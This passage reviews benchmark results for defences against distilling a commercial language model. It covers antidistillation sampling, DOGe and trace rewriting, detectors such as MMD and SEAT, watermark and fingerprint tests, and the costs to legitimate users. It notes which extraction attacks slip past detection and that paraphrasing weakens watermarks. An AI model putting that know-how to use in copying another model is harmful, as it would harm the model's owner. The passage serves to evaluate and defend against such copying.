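Each attacker faced three defences meant to make the model's answers less useful for training a copy: antidistillation sampling; DOGe, which adjusts the model's last layer; and Trace Rewriting, in which a language model rewrites each answer before the customer gets it. The table gives the copies' average accuracy on six tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic.

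| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS copy's accuracy by 3.5 points and the SeqKD copy's by 0.8, while the SODA copy improved slightly. Even after the largest drop, the copy kept 94% of the accuracy it had without the defence. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. The benchmark also evaluates only the copies, so it doesn't measure how much less useful the altered answers would have been to a reader.

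The benchmark paper suggests that the results differ because the attacks use the answers differently. The training settings could also explain the difference. The SeqKD copy trained for at most about 31 steps on its 1,000 answers, while the QEDKS copy trained for up to 125 steps at ten times the learning rate. The SeqKD copy may therefore have learned too little from the answers for a defence to have much effect.

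A separate test with a different pair of models also supports this reading. SeqKD copies scored 60.70% after training on 100 answers, 61.10% after 1,000 and 60.54% after 10,000. With 100 answers, the copy trains for only about three steps, so nearly all of its accuracy must have come from the model the attacker started with. The benchmark is good evidence that a defence's measured effect depends on the attack, but weaker evidence about how well these defences would work against a company that trains on millions of answers.

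Detection also depended on the attack. The detectors MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS queries, but MMD flagged none of SeqKD's and SEAT only one. PRADA, an older detector based on distances between inputs, flagged one SeqKD batch, no QEDKS batches and one of the four honest batches. Four honest batches are too few to measure false alarms, since a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of around 50%.

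Methods for proving afterwards that a model was copied did no better. One of them, Radioactivity, puts a statistical mark in the victim's text and looks for traces of it in suspect models. For QEDKS copies, the test gave a p-value of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ when the training answers carried the mark and 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ when they didn't. An owner who relied on this test could accuse a developer whose model had never learned from marked text.

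DuFFin, which compares models' answers to a set of probe questions, measured 70.5% agreement between the victim and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a control from the same family that was not copied from the victim. The highest agreement for an actual copy was 46.7%.

Rewriting the answers can weaken such marks, but it also damages the training material. Translating the answers into French and back lowered the copies' accuracy by 5 to 11 points, while paraphrasing lowered it by less than 4 points. The benchmark tested rewriting only against methods that mark text, so it doesn't show whether paraphrasing would undo antidistillation sampling.

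### What legitimate users and researchers lose

Hiding a model's reasoning removes one way to check its answers. A programmer who can read every step may notice where the model misunderstood the task, but a summary may leave that step out. Outside researchers also lose material they use to study how models reason. OpenAI has also added checks that can withhold text during generation if it might reveal protected reasoning, and these could delay or interrupt responses to legitimate requests.

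Account checks are hardest for people with few resources. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudulent users exploited these routes most. Students and small research groups must now prove more to get access. Companies that run automated jobs day and night can also look suspicious, as can customers who share an account or connect through a reseller.

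Silently changing the answers harms a wrongly flagged user more than refusing to answer. MMLU, one of the tests in the benchmark above, has 14,042 test questions. A researcher evaluating a commercial model may send all of them from one new account in a night, in a fixed format and without a pause. A detector could easily flag this as distillation. If the provider then quietly switched the account to a weaker model, the researcher would publish a score for the wrong system. After a ban or an error message, the researcher would at least know to discard the results.
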